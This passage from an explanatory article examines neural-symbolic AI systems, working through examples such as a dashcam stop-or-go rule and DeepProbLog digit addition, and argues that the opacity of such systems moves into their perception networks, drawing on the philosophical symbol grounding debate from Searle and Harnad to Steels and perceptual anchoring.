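# Symbol grounding and the opacity of perception in neural-symbolic AI

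## How a neural-symbolic system gets from an image to a decision

A neural-symbolic (also written "neuro-symbolic" or "neurosymbolic") AI system uses a neural network to turn raw input, such as an image, into named symbols, and explicit rules to derive a decision from those symbols. This design combines two old traditions of artificial intelligence. Neural networks learn from examples and handle images and sound well, but a person who looks inside one finds only numbers. Rules written in logic are readable, but they cannot take pixels as input. Mättas, Järv and Tammet (2026), in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe the field's aim as systems that are "effective, interpretable, reliable, and accountable". Researchers disagree about how interpretable these systems are, and the disagreement centers on how the two parts fit together.

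The term "neural-symbolic" also covers other arrangements. In some game-playing programs, a search procedure calls a network to judge positions, and in some theorem provers, a network proposes steps that a proof checker accepts or rejects. Mättas and colleagues distinguish nine patterns. In the one discussed here, a perception network outputs symbols and a rule engine takes them as input.

### The two parts at work

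*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses a running example simplified from a driving dataset called BDD-OIA. A system receives a single dashcam image and must choose between "stop" and "go". It should stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A programmer can write that rule in one line, but nobody can write a similar rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, because clothing, posture, distance and weather all change the image. The designer therefore writes the traffic rule by hand and has a neural network learn to recognize red lights and pedestrians.

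That network is the perception module, called the concept extractor in technical papers. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In the dashcam system, the network takes in an image and gives each symbol a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the symbol applies to the image. A symbol, which many papers call a "concept", is a named variable that the rules use, here "red light" or "pedestrian". The second part of the system, called the rule layer or inference layer, receives only these probabilities, not the pixels. It produces the task label, which is the system's final prediction, here "stop" or "go".

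Suppose the perception module outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and that the two are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change how likely the other is. Two yes-or-no symbols allow four assignments, and the rule gives each one a label.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
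| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probabilities of the three "stop" rows add up to 0.92. Only the last row leads to "go", so a quicker calculation is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The system picks the more probable label, and the car stops.

The same bookkeeping works for any set of symbols and rules. Write x for the input, c for a complete assignment of values to the symbols, y for a task label and K for the rules. Then

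P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every assignment c that entails y under K.

The system calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities that the perception module gives to each combination of symbol values from which the rules derive that label. Where the rules don't give every combination exactly one label, Marconato and colleagues also divide by a constant so that the probabilities sum to one. A label that no combination supports gets probability zero, so the system can never output it. This is why such systems are guaranteed to obey their rules, but the guarantee covers only symbols and labels.

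Assuming independence is convenient but not necessary, because the formula accepts any joint probabilities. In the dashcam case, no dependence between the symbols could push the chance of "stop" below 0.90. The number of rows in the sum doubles with each added symbol, from four rows for two symbols to more than a million for twenty, so practical systems have to compile the rules into a compact circuit that computes the same total without listing every row.

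### Adding handwritten digits

In the standard test task, the system receives two images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of such images, and must output the sum of the digits. The symbols are the two digits, the rule is ordinary addition, and the task label is a number from 0 to 18. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task along with the system of the same name, now the best-known probabilistic neural-symbolic system.

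DeepProbLog builds on ProbLog, a logic programming language. A logic program is a list of facts and of rules saying that one thing holds whenever certain others do, and the user queries it to learn whether a statement follows. ProbLog attaches a probability to each fact. The programmer normally sets these probabilities by hand, for example giving a burglary a probability of 0.1 in a program about house alarms. DeepProbLog's only addition is to let a neural network supply the probabilities instead. The program for digit addition needs two lines. The first declares that a network, which has about 44,000 parameters, reads digits from images, and the second defines the sum.

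In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a longer version of the work, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) query the probability that an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 sum to 1. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give that sum. The network gives the first image 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". The answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. The remaining probability goes to other sums, because the network also assigns some probability to incorrect digits for each image.

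The built-in rule improves accuracy, most of all when data are scarce. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a plain network that maps the two images straight to one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog scored 97.2% and the plain network 93.5%. With 3,000 they scored 92.2% and 78.3%, and with 300 they scored 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's result then varied widely from run to run. The gap arises because the plain network has to learn what a hundred pairs of digits add up to, while DeepProbLog's network has only ten digits to tell apart. The team also kept the trained digit network unchanged and swapped in rules for adding two-digit numbers, which a plain network does not allow. This system scored 93.4%, compared with 95.2% for one trained on the harder task from the start.

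### What other systems do with the rules

Three other families combine the same ingredients differently, and they differ most in whether they still use the rules after training. Logic tensor networks and abductive learning do, as DeepProbLog does, but semantic loss does not. Semantic loss, described in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), turns the rules into a training penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula above gives to the correct label. For the dashcam image, the penalty is 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and 2.53 if it is "go". After training, the network outputs the label directly, and nothing forces that label to obey the rules. Logic tensor networks, described in *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), replace true and false with degrees of truth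 between 0 and 1, and words like "or" with arithmetic. In a common version, set out in *NeuPSL* (2022), "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. This also gives 0.92 for the dashcam image, but it would give the redundant statement "red light or red light" a score of 0.99, although its probability is 0.9. To decide, the system takes the most probable symbol assignment and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules. Abductive learning, described in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019), runs the rules backwards during training, from the label to the symbols that could explain it, and forwards when it decides.

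According to Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, one advantage of explicit rules is that a person can inspect the system's reasoning while it is in use. If the rules serve only as a penalty during training, the system produces no derivation that a person could inspect for an explanation.

### Where the training signal comes from

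A perception module can learn its symbols in two ways. Under symbol supervision, a person marks whether each training image shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian, and the network learns each symbol directly from those marks, as any image classifier would. Under label supervision, each training image has only a task label, such as "stop" or "go", with no marks for red lights or pedestrians.

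The rule layer allows the second method to teach the network about pedestrians. Let r and p be the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian", so that the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). If the correct label is "stop", training should raise this probability, which increases at a rate of 1 − p = 0.8 with respect to r and 1 − r = 0.1 with respect to p. The correction therefore pushes "red light" up eight times as strongly as "pedestrian", whether or not the picture contains a red light. Backpropagation, the usual method, then applies the correction to the network's parameters by calculating how each one contributed to the output.

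Manhaeve and colleagues give a worked example of the same form. A player tosses two coins and draws a ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network has to learn to recognise heads from records of wins and losses alone. With heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the two rates are 0.4 and 0.05, again a ratio of eight. The rule layer needs only the network's outputs to calculate these rates. The paper describes the logical and neural sides as each "treating the other as a black box". This is convenient for the engineer because almost any network will fit.

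Abductive learning gets its training signal differently and does not require differentiable rules, as Gao and Jiang (2026) point out in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) divides the procedure into two steps. Suppose the module outputs 0.4 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian" on an image whose label is "stop". Its most probable assignment, neither symbol, would yield "go". The reasoning program first lists the three assignments that yield "stop", then selects the one closest to the module's output, which here is a red light without a pedestrian. That assignment becomes the training target for the image, as if a person had labeled the symbols. The network is retrained on this target, and the cycle repeats.

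Dai and colleagues compare this to how Charles Bowditch deciphered a Mayan calendar inscription. Bowditch could read some of the number signs. He had no answer key for the others, so he tried numbers whose signs looked similar and kept the reading that made the calendar arithmetic come out right.

Most neural-symbolic systems learn from task labels alone, which Marconato and colleagues attribute to the cost of annotating symbols. For a driving system with twenty symbols, annotators would have to make twenty judgements per image, compared with one for the label. The saving is small in digit addition, but in medicine or traffic each annotation may need a trained annotator. Researchers also promote learning from labels as an advantage, saying that a system given the rules and the outcomes will work out the intermediate symbols for itself. The symbols are then latent variables, meaning quantities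 inside the model whose values are not given in the training data. Training checks them only through the labels, so a system can learn to predict the right label from wrong symbols.

### The claim of interpretability

The argument that neural-symbolic systems are interpretable begins with a criticism of ordinary neural networks. Manhaeve and colleagues write that deep learning models offer "neither justifications nor explanations", and that experts in the subject at hand can neither understand nor modify them. Badreddine and colleagues likewise write that sub-symbolic models lack comprehensibility, while symbolic AI works with "human-readable symbols". On this view, a neural-symbolic system uses a network only for the task that requires one and does the rest in a form people can inspect.

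For the dashcam image, the open part would show roughly that the system chose "stop" because it assigned 0.9 to "red light" and the rule requires a stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. A person can check that step by hand and change it. If a passenger reports that there is no red light, someone can set that symbol to 0, and the rule layer recomputes the chance of "stop" as 0.2 and switches to "go". If the law changes, an engineer can rewrite the rule without changing the network. Marconato and colleagues list among the design's main benefits that users can inspect the predicted symbols and the steps of inference, trace a decision back to them, and supply corrections. They add that this benefit depends on the symbols having the right meaning.

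Marra and colleagues write that neural-symbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design" if the reasoning does not grow too complex to follow and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. A trace through the rules then shows which symbols produced the prediction and how. The trace is faithful to the symbolic computation in that it lists the steps that took place, but it does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Critics of the design hold that the opacity has merely moved into the network.

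## The argument that opacity moves into perception

Critics who claim that opacity has moved need a definition under which one part of a system can be opaque while another is not. The philosophical debate goes back to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, quotes Humphreys's 2009 definition: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature rules out knowing them all. The definition applies to processes, so the rule layer can be transparent while the network is opaque. It is also relative to a person, so the same process may be transparent to an engineer but opaque to a passenger. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*,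 notes, however, that "opacity" sometimes refers to a property of an AI system and sometimes to the situation of the people dealing with it.

Beisbart objects that Humphreys leaves open which steps of a computation count. A computation described coarsely has few steps, and a person can know them all. If every addition counts as a step, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A practical version of this is enough for the argument about perception, namely that a system is opaque to a person who cannot find out, from what is available, why it produced its result.

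The causes of opacity also matter, because some are easier to remove than others. A company may conceal how its system works, or users may lack the skill to follow a description of it. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) traces this second cause to the sociologist Jenna Burrell, among others. Disclosure would fix the first problem and training the second, but neither would remove the opacity that Burrell finds in machine learning itself. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's 2016 description of it as a mismatch between optimization in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Even experts with full access to a network face this kind of opacity. Alvarado goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from any person's limits.

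Creel divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. In the dashcam system, anyone who reads the one-line traffic rule has functional transparency for the rule layer, but nobody has it for the perception module. An engineer knows the algorithm that trained the network but not the one that training produced. The engineer can also print every parameter and, in principle, trace one image through the network. As Creel points out, this does not reveal why the network classified the image correctly or how much each artificial neuron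 contributed.

### Three demands on an explanation

People ask different things of an explanation, and a trace through the rules meets some of these demands better than others.

| Demand | Question about the dashcam system | What a trace through the rules provides |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the system reach "stop" by these steps? | The steps, if the system uses its rules to decide |
| Truth | Is there a red light in the scene? | A true answer only if the symbol is right |
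| Reasons for the symbols | Why did the network assign "red light" to this image? | Nothing |

An explanation can meet any one of these demands and fail another. If an engineer discovers that a cyclist's red jacket triggered the "red light" symbol, the engineer knows why the network assigned the symbol, even though the scene contains no red light. An explanation can also be true without being faithful. If there is a red light, a person can apply the traffic rule afterwards and give a true account of why the car ought to stop, but a network trained with semantic loss does not use the rule to reach its decision.

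Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, make a similar division for audits in pharmaceutical manufacturing. In their proposed design, a formal process model determines which task comes next, and a language model carries it out. An auditor would ask why the task came up at that point, what evidence the language model used and how it reached its judgement, and whether the output met the formal constraints. They call the process trace "faithful by construction", but regard the language model's rationale as a reconstruction that may not match its computation. One of the language model's tasks is to rate a manufacturing fault as minor, major or critical, where a critical rating requires a notice to the regulator. The software can check that the rating is one of these three words, but not whether it fits the fault. If the language model rates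 a critical fault as minor, the regulator isn't notified, even though the trace shows that the process followed every rule.

Simulations raise the same issue. According to Beisbart, a climate simulation's justification for its outcome is conditional on the model's assumptions and the starting conditions. A claim about the real climate needs an unconditional justification, which a flawless calculation alone cannot supply.

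### The argument in steps

With these distinctions, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rule layer receives the values of the symbols and no other information about the image.
2. An explanation drawn from the rule layer is true of the scene only if the symbols it cites are correct.
3. A neural network assigns the symbols, and people cannot read how it does so.
4. Therefore the explanation is conditional: it accounts for the decision only on the assumption that the cited symbols are correct, and nobody can confirm that assumption by reading the system.
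5. Therefore the opacity of the system now lies in its perception module.

Step 2 concerns a single image. Correct grounding is a stronger condition, because the network must assign "red light" to every image that contains a red light and to no others. Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol comes to stand for anything, in 1990. A badly grounded symbol can still be right on a particular image. If the network assigns "red light" to red lights and pedestrians alike, an explanation that cites the symbol is still true whenever a red light is present. Someone who wants to rely on the system's explanations in general needs the grounding to be correct, or nearly so.

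Marconato and colleagues illustrate the failure with their driving example. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and no traffic light is in view. The network outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the same numbers as in the earlier calculation, so the rule layer again gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. The trace cites a red light and the rule that a red light requires a stop. The inference is valid, the trace records it accurately, and stopping is the right decision, but the explanation is false because there is no red light. A system that consistently confuses pedestrians with red lights can make decisions as accurately as one that tells them apart, so checking its decisions does not reveal the error.

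A passenger who tries to correct the explanation can make matters worse. If the passenger sets "red light" to its correct value of 0, the probability of "stop" falls to 0.2 as before, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. Nearly all the system's evidence that someone was in the road had gone into the wrong symbol. To correct the system safely, the passenger would have to notice both that "red light" was too high and "pedestrian" too low.

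### Ordinary error is enough

The argument holds even if the network does not systematically confuse two things. Suppose an explanation cites ten symbols, each symbol is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so about four explanations in ten would contain at least one false statement about the scene. For the whole explanation to be right 95% of the time, each symbol would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

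Independence is a strong assumption, since fog or a dirty lens can cause errors in several symbols at once. All ten symbols would be right 95% of the time if errors always occurred together, but 50% of the time if they never overlapped. Individual error rates therefore don't determine how often a whole explanation is right, so a developer would have to measure that.

The number of symbols an explanation has to cite also depends on the decision. One red light is enough to justify "stop", but an explanation of "go" has to cite the absence of every reason to stop. If there were twenty such reasons, and the system judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, an explanation of "go" would be entirely correct only about 36% of the time.

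A shorter explanation is still conditional on the symbols it cites, but it reduces the problem by citing fewer of them. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, search for a smallest set of symbols that determines a decision whatever the other symbols are. In one of their examples, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is greater. The leading digits are enough to decide this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. If the system reads each digit correctly 95% of the time, an explanation that cites all six digits would be fully right about 74% of the time, and one that cites only the two leading digits about 90% of the time.

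### Incomplete, misleading or worthless

Critics draw conclusions of different strength from the argument, and the stronger ones need more than its steps supply.

| Conclusion | Steps it uses | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is incomplete | 1 and 3 | Nothing |
| The explanation can mislead | 1, 2 and 3 | The network sometimes assigns wrong symbols, and readers accept them |
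| Nothing has been gained | 1, 2 and 3 | No other method shows how far to trust the symbols, and readable rules have no value of their own |

A trace through the rule layer would be incomplete even if the network never made a mistake. The rule layer does not receive the pixels, so the trace cannot show why the network produced a symbol, and nobody can find the reason by reading the network. Marra and colleagues make this argument, but they do not regard the gap as a defect in every setting. They write that explanations may be optional if people already have enough reason to trust a system.

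The claim that explanations can mislead depends partly on how people read them. Marconato and colleagues expect readers to take symbol names at face value, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what the programmer intended. They imagine a program for adding two digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. After training, the network might use the "left" symbols for the right digit and vice versa. Every sum would still be correct, but every explanation would give the digits in the wrong order. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer may prove that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof applies to actual pedestrians only if the network assigns that symbol to them.

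Researchers have made this criticism since at least 2023. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso (2023) opposed the belief that people can better understand learned symbols because the symbols comply with the rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, a later, longer study by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), concluded that the problem casts doubt on the "trustworthiness and interpretability" of existing systems. The 2026 review by Marconato and colleagues specifies that interpretability and the reuse of symbols in new tasks depend on correct grounding, while the accuracy of the labels and their compliance with the rules do not. A system with wrong symbols is therefore still usable where people need only correct decisions that obey the rules.

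None of these works concludes that nothing has been gained. Paul and colleagues use some of the strongest language, calling the neural component "still an opaque black-box" and the resulting decisions sometimes impossible for people to comprehend. They also say that the interaction between network and rules makes a system harder to understand. Yet they argue that the division of labor should make formal explanation easier, since a program can first find the symbols responsible for a decision and then examine only the parts of the input behind those symbols. The strongest conclusion also rules out evidence from testing. A developer can compare the "pedestrian" symbol with a thousand images that people have labeled and learn how often it is wrong without reading the network's parameters. Whether the strongest conclusion holds depends on how much such evidence is worth, and the opacity of the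 network does not settle that question.

### Objections to the premises

The premise that the rule layer decides from symbols alone is false of some hybrid systems, such as networks trained with semantic loss. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, claims more broadly that neural components come to dominate when visual input is noisy, so that the symbolic part becomes "a post-hoc filter rather than a reasoning engine". Its main figures come from NS-DR, a hybrid system that answers questions about videos of colliding objects. NS-DR scored 74.1% on questions about what would happen next, but 42.2% on questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The drop shows that the system handles the second type of question poorly, but this is weak evidence that its network bypasses its rules. Where a network does bypass its rules, the objection does not help defenders of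 the design, because the trace is then unfaithful as well.

Many systems also lack the clean list of named symbols that the argument assumes. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies by how readable they found the decision process and the link between network and logic. They placed 74 in the lowest class, where the link is mostly a list of unnamed numbers, 110 in the next, where it is partly readable, and only seven in the three higher classes. They conclude that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined". Their standard is strict, however. They put a system with explicit rules and named symbols, such as colors, shapes and digits, in the lowest class because a network's weights produce those symbols. The classification therefore assumes that an opaque perception module makes the whole system opaque, so the count is not independent evidence for that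 view.

Another objection is that an explanation can be useful even when a wrong symbol makes it false of the scene, because someone repairing the system needs to know what it computed, including its errors. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects. A large pretrained model extracts the objects and their properties, and a program uses them to answer a question. The system wrongly answered "rubber", and the extracted symbols showed that the model had misidentified a green cylinder as rubber, which the answer alone would not have revealed. This advantage counts against the claim that nothing has been gained. But people had a reason to inspect the symbols in this case because the answer was wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red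 light, nobody has that reason because the decision is right.

The premise that people cannot read the network has exceptions too. A designer could detect red lights with a short program that counts bright red pixels in the upper half of the image. Anyone who read the program could see why it assigned the symbol and predict that the brake lights of a tall truck might trigger it by mistake. Nobody knows how to write such a program for pedestrians. If a perception module used a program for red lights and a network for pedestrians, its opacity would vary from symbol to symbol. An explanation could be complete if it cited only a red light, but not if it cited a pedestrian.

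According to Paul and colleagues, networks in hybrid systems should be simpler because each has a narrower task. In one of their test problems, the system has to find the shortest path from a figure to a flag on a grid of 25 cells while avoiding ghosts. A network that solved the whole puzzle would take in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 color values. In the hybrid system, the network classifies one cell at a time, from 1,200 values, and the rules find the path. A smaller network is easier for a formal reasoning program to analyze, but not necessarily for a person to understand. Creel discusses the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's stricter test, which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. DeepProbLog's digit network also has a narrow task, but it has about 44,000 parameters. Looking at each one for a second would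 take a person more than twelve hours, and they would still not know how the network tells a 3 from an 8.

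## What the symbol grounding problem is, and which version matters here

In the opacity argument, a symbol is correctly grounded if the network's use of it matches the meaning its name already has, such as the English meaning of "pedestrian". Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long debated a more basic question, which is whether the symbols in a computer mean anything to the computer itself. People call both questions "symbol grounding", so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

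### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the view that a computer with the right program literally understands language. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story says that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, readers infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could make such inferences too.

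Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which characters to hand out in response to which others. He can follow the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes. If the rules are good enough, people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle would then be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding a word of Chinese, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

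Some researchers replied that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera. Searle answered that the camera would only send more Chinese characters into the room. The person inside would match them by shape as before, without knowing where they came from. The rule layer of the dashcam system is in a similar position. If "red light" and "pedestrian" arrived as two Chinese characters, the person could apply the rule for stopping correctly without learning that it was about traffic.

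In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad accepted Searle's argument and used it to pose a problem that any theory of the mind as a computer has to solve. Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper, with explicit rules for combining them by shape alone. People must also be able to interpret the tokens systematically as being about something. In an ordinary computer program, people supply that interpretation. Harnad asked how it could belong to the system itself rather than being merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

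Harnad compared the task to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts using a language they know and their experience of the world. Someone with no first language could never start, because every definition would lead only to more unknown characters. Harnad thought that a program with only symbols is in this second position.

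### Harnad's solution

Harnad proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols to the senses and building all other symbols out of these. His proposal starts from two human abilities. People can discriminate between things, judging whether two are the same and how much they differ. They can also identify things, giving one name to everything in a category. A person who sees two horses can tell them apart and also identify both as horses rather than mules or donkeys.

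Discrimination requires only what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the many shapes of horses on the retina. Comparing two icons shows how alike they are. Icons are no use for naming, however, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, with no boundary between, for example, horses and donkeys.

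Identification therefore needs categorical representations, which are icons reduced to the "invariant features" that reliably separate members of a category from anything one might confuse with them. The name "horse" can then attach to whatever has the invariant features of horses. Harnad says the name has no meaning at this stage, because names that never combine into statements are "just an inert taxonomy".

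Symbolic representations combine grounded symbols into new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are each grounded in sensory features, a person can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and the new symbol inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from this description. Harnad argued that the rest of a language could be built in the same way, with a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

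In this scheme, the neural network's only job is to find the invariant features. It takes in icons together with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it no longer confuses the categories. Harnad argued that such features must exist, because people do sort horses from other animals by looking. Some philosophers doubted this, because no feature seems common to every view of every horse, but he replied that nobody had yet searched properly. Image classifiers have since largely supported his view, but people still cannot read what features the networks have found.

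He also regarded any such solution as provisional. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people apply the name "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which looks the same. The features they used to identify gold no longer suffice, so they have to find new ones. Likewise, a network's features are reliable only for telling apart the confusable things it has encountered.

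### How current hybrids differ

The dashcam system superficially resembles Harnad's hybrid. A network connects images to names, and a rule combines the names, so that "red light or pedestrian" defines "stop" much as "horse & stripes" defines "zebra". But Harnad insisted that his hybrid would have no autonomous symbolic level. In what he called a "dedicated" symbol system, both the rules and the icons and features behind a symbol would constrain what the system does with it. He criticized the idea that thinking is a self-contained module that engineers need only connect to cameras and other devices.

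Many current systems contain such a module, which is why DeepProbLog could use new rules without retraining the network. Harnad did not work out the details of a dedicated system and knew of no formal analysis of one, so it is hard to say what it would do instead. But the separation he rejected also makes the rule layer readable. If each step of reasoning also depended on features inside the network, the symbols might be better connected to the world, but the reasoning would become as hard to follow as the perception.

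The two designs can also differ in how the network learns. Harnad's network receives feedback about names, which amounts to symbol supervision. Most networks in neural-symbolic systems are trained on task labels alone, and Harnad's account gives no reason to expect that such a network will learn the features of pedestrians in particular.

Harnad also warned that programmers easily read their own meanings into a program's symbols. He suggested, half seriously, that they write the symbols in Chinese code to prevent this. The rule layer of the dashcam system would work the same if someone replaced "pedestrian" with an unfamiliar character. A passenger who saw that character in an explanation would know to ask which images produce it, but few people would think to ask this about the English word.

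### Must the meaning come from the system itself?

Later authors disagreed about how much help a system may have. Taddeo and Floridi set out the zero semantical commitment condition in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). A system that solves the problem may have its own sensors, algorithms and other resources, but no meanings may be built into it or supplied from outside. They tested eight proposed solutions against this condition, and all of them failed.

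Harnad's hybrid failed because of how it learns. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot with a video camera that forms the category "quadruped animal", and they ask where the category came from. If people trained the robot's network on examples, they chose the examples and gave the feedback. If the network looked for patterns without feedback, people still built in its biases and judged whether the patterns made sense. In both cases the meaning came from people. Taddeo and Floridi don't deny that such a robot could work well.

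In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) agreed that learning from human examples is not enough, but claimed that robots had already gone beyond this. For Steels, a symbol is grounded if there is an effective method, such as an image classifier, for deciding whether it applies to an object. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could find and approach a pyramid on command, met that standard, but its programmers had worked out every meaning in advance. Steels therefore wanted robots that develop their own categories and words.

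In the experiment he describes, two robots face a table with colored samples. One robot selects a sample, finds a color category that fits it and none of the others, and says its word for that category. The other robot points to the sample that best matches its own category for the word. The robots start with no categories and no words. A robot that cannot distinguish a sample from the others creates a new category around that sample's color, and a robot that lacks a word makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". After a success, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. In a population of 20, the robots came to share a vocabulary and succeeded in almost every game. Their color categories became similar but never identical.

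Not everyone accepted that this settled the matter. Cangelosi argued in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the most research was still needed on the step from naming things to relating symbols to one another, which Harnad had illustrated with the zebra. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) objected that Steels's robots still manipulate symbols by rule, and that the experimenters decided what counted as success. The robots model part of what language does, but Müller argued that a model of something need not produce what the real thing produces.

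Müller also argued that nothing could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. A symbol has a meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, and nothing is right or wrong for a system that has no goals. Yet the condition seems to exclude goals, whether designers build them in or supply them later. Taddeo and Floridi's proposal, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, starts from internal states that correlate with the actions of an agent, such as a simple machine that follows walls. Müller replies that if the machine is trying to achieve something, it has a goal and violates the condition; otherwise, its states have no more meaning than the movements of a sunflower that turns toward the sun.

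Müller concluded that there are two symbol grounding problems, and named them after David Chalmers's hard and easy problems of consciousness. The hard problem is how anything physical gives rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. The easy problem, the only one Müller considers urgent, is how to explain what meaning enables people to do and reproduce it in machines.

### Anchoring

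Roboticists have worked on a narrower problem, called anchoring, that avoids most of this dispute. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined it as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol for a physical object and the sensor data that come from that object. Their examples were an unmanned aircraft that watched traffic and a robot that moved around an office. According to Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, anchoring concerns symbols for particular objects, such as "cup-22", and not for general properties, such as "blue".

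Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrols a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose. It sees two green garbage cans and creates a record, called an anchor, for each. The anchor contains a symbol for the can, the current sensor data, and the best estimate of its properties. When the robot approaches a can and smells ethanol, it stores the smell in that can's anchor. The anchor keeps the smell when the robot moves and the camera image changes. If a can is missing from where the robot expects it, its anchor gradually loses "life", and the robot eventually deletes the anchor.

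This exposes errors that a check of general symbols would miss. If the robot swapped the two anchors, "green" and "garbage can" would still be true of both objects, but the robot would report the ethanol in the wrong can. A car that tracks several people could also confuse which of them had just stepped behind a van.

But anchoring does not settle whether the label "pedestrian" is correct. A system with good anchoring could follow the same person from one frame to the next while consistently calling that person a red light. The framework assumes a relation that pairs each descriptive word with values of a measurable property, such as "green" with a range of hues. In a neural-symbolic system, the perception module has to learn that relation, and the opacity argument concerns whether it has learned the right one.

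### Meaning for the system and agreement with a name

Disputes about Harnad's problem are mostly about whether symbols mean something to the system itself. But the reader of an explanation needs the system to use each symbol in a way that matches its name. Two imaginary cases show that a system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Suppose a clerk who reads no English sits in a room like Searle's. Photographs arrive as lists of numbers. The clerk looks up the numbers in a rulebook and, when the rules require it, stamps the list with the word "PEDESTRIAN". The stamp appears on every list that comes from a photograph of a pedestrian and on no others. The word means nothing to the clerk, and Searle would add that it means nothing to the room as a whole. A driver who relies on the stamp still always receives correct information. If the rule layer then concludes "stop", an explanation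 that cites a pedestrian is true.

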